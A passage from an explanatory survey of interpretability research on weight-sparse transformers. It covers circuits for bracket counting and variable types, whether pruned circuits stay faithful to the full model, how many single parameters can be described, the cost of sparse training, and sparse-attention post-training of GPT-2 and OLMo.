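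The account of the circuit correctly predicted mistakes on text unlike the text used to find it, which is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same kind of average, although a model could fail on long lists for other reasons.

Someone browsing attention maps would probably skip the counting head. For a 40-token input, the last row is 40 cells of about 0.025, and it would look the same for any other 40 tokens. No cell in that row would reach Wan and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 for a link, or even the 0.05 that Anand and colleagues preferred. Sorting maps by shape, as Katzy and colleagues did for StarCoder2, would tend to put this head in the same cluster whether the list was flat or nested. Wen and colleagues had already shown that a model can match brackets with equal attention everywhere, but they had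 fixed the attention in advance, whereas this head learned to spread its attention evenly during training.

The second head's map is unusual because the explanation depends on how much weight leaves the sink, not on which tokens receive it. If a researcher hid the sink and rescaled each row to sum to 1, the difference between flat and nested lists could disappear from the heatmap.

The account of this circuit is less complete than the one for quotes. Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant, including 48 neurons in a later layer, and rescaling two values to compensate. They call the averaged value the "list depth", but the head as they describe it doesn't subtract brackets that have already closed. In `[[1, 2], [3`, it would count three opening brackets although the depth is two.

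### Remembering the type of a variable

The third task begins with either `current = set()` or `current = ""`. When `current` appears again later, the model has to continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. Gao and colleagues believe that it does this in two hops:

1. A head in layer 4, which attends to recent tokens, copies the name `current` to the position of `set()` or `""`.
2. A head in layer 6 matches the later `current` with the copied name. It then brings back the information about whether the value was a set or a string.

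The second head's map has a bright link from `current` to `set()`, which a programmer would probably read as the model looking up the variable's first value. That reading is right, but the map can't show how the head found `set()`. The two tokens have nothing obvious in common, and the match depends on the name that the earlier head copied to `set()`, as the match at the comma did in the docstring model. The earlier head's map only shows attention to nearby tokens.

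Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partially interpretable. The variable in these prompts was also always called `current`. The circuit therefore doesn't show whether the model could keep two variables apart, which is most of what makes this task difficult in real code. (They did write a version of the task with varying names, but the circuit they describe comes from the version with one name.)

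### Pruning can produce a different mechanism

Switching off most of a model may leave a circuit that works differently from the full model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked readable, but several did not match what the full model was doing.

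In one of Drori's examples, the model has to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase about someone with a male or female name. In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name, which is "Rita" in the example. Pruning removed this head's queries and keys, which made its attention uniform. The pruned circuit still chose the right pronoun, because the head's remaining values were large at names and close to zero elsewhere.

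The error on long lists suggests that pruning didn't also produce the flat map in the bracket circuit, because the full model made that error. If the full model's head attended only to brackets, adding numbers to the list wouldn't dilute its output.

Drori found other mismatches:

- The search found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which male names require the word "is" and female names require "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for the real pronoun task.
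- Some nodes changed their role. One was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the pruned one.
- In a task with two names, the correct pronoun matched the first name. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the pruned circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

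These results don't refute the three Python circuits. Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would then have needed around 100 nodes. Some of the problem also came from the final rescaling of the residual stream, which amplifies whatever remains after an ablation, as Rushing and Nanda found. Preventing this amplification made the circuits much larger. It also helped one model handle names of the same gender but made another model worse.

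Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which any node that supposedly doesn't matter should be replaceable with its value from some other text. Drori limits the criticism to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is a good idea.

### How many single parameters can be described?

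Three circuits cover very little of a model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled non-zero parameters without choosing a task first. They removed one parameter at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions describing those places, with conditions such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

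To test a description, they restored the parameter only where the description applied. The description passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the parameter everywhere else undid at most 25%. The table shows the percentage of parameters with a description that passed. The last column uses ten new samples of text and counts only parameters whose descriptions passed reliably.

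| Model | Text used to write the description | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text, and there sparsity raised the share from 1.5% to 9.6%. The absolute numbers are less certain, because they changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the models' ranking stayed the same.

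Even in the Python model, about 85% of the non-zero parameters had no description that passed. Some of them may have a clear role that the method can't express, because the functions only use nearby tokens and rarely capture conditions like "inside an open string". A successful description also shows only when a parameter matters, not what it computes. The sample came from the feed-forward layers, so these percentages don't measure how many of the parameters behind the attention maps can be described.

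### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is mainly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero parameters don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues estimate that an Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software would help, but they expect sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

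Size is a second problem. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, although widening a model while holding that number fixed improved its code predictions and made its circuits smaller. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations. A post from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the expense "a terrible cost" and describes having to train special models as a downside the researchers accept to get clean circuits.

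Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal vectors before every attention and feed-forward layer. In a four-layer sparse model, they changed the value that represents the type of quote from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line should end in a colon.

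In results they present as preliminary, Gao and colleagues used the bridges to find a direction in the dense model that controls the answer. This doesn't show that the dense model computes the answer through the same circuit as the sparse model, particularly since training had pushed the two models to correspond.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each of a dense model's matrices as the product of two sparse ones, instead of training a separate sparse model. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few entries and writes to a few, so researchers can remove the units one at a time. After replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small and fine-tuning the result, they reached a loss of 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch, with the same number of non-zero parameters, reached 3.45.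 Their method used 21 million tokens, not counting the text already used to train GPT-2, while the sparse model used 2.9 billion.

On a docstring task and a task with names, removing the circuits found in the sparse model barely changed the answers or even improved them, while removing the circuits that Yan and colleagues found in the factorised model made the answers worse. This is a weak test of Gao and colleagues' models, because the sparse model in the comparison kept about a third of its parameters, while theirs kept as few as one in 1,000, and it had no limit on active values.

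Yan and colleagues also used their units to examine one attention map from a head in layer 9. Removing one unit from the head's query moved much of the attention to the first token and changed one attention weight by 0.775. So a small, identifiable part of the model can control a whole map, at least on that prompt. The test measured the change in attention, so it doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on the map.

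### Making attention sparse after training

If the aim is to read attention maps, another option is to remove attention weights instead of parameters. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues start from a trained model and add a gate to every pair of tokens:

$$\mathrm{output}=\left[A\odot\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right]V$$

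Each entry of A is a gate that is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open), and the query and key determine the probability of a 1. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss near a chosen limit. A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas softmax alone always leaves a small weight on it.

GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its links, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. On a 64-token text, this leaves an average GPT-2 head with about nine non-zero cells if the percentage includes the masked half of the map, or about five if it doesn't. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo.

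The GPT-2 circuit for copying a sequence of letters shrank from 61 heads to 9, and the maps of those 9 heads showed the regular pattern of induction heads more clearly. Across four other tasks, including docstring completion in OLMo, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links. The sink also faded, with the sparse GPT-2 giving the first token almost no attention from layer 5 on, probably because a head with all its gates closed can be inactive without a sink.

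Draye and colleagues also traced how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Most of the influence passed through five heads in the sparse model and over forty in the original. The five heads appeared to work in parallel, each carrying information directly from "large" to the last token. The researchers traced this with cross-layer transcoders, which replace the feed-forward layers with readable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps, so the finding that the five heads work in parallel needs a separate check.

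Sparse attention doesn't solve the problems in the three Python circuits. The string-closing head already has essentially one bright cell, and removing the faint ones wouldn't show the type of quote. Sparsity would cause more trouble for the counting head, which needs a link to every token because it averages them all. A penalty on links would push the model to count brackets in some other way, so the new map might be much easier to read, but it would show a different method of counting.

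Draye and colleagues compared each sparse GPT-2 head's remaining links with the same number of strongest links in the original head. Only 5–10% matched, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. They regard this as an expected result of reorganising the model, but it makes the sparse model's maps a poor guide to understanding the original GPT-2.
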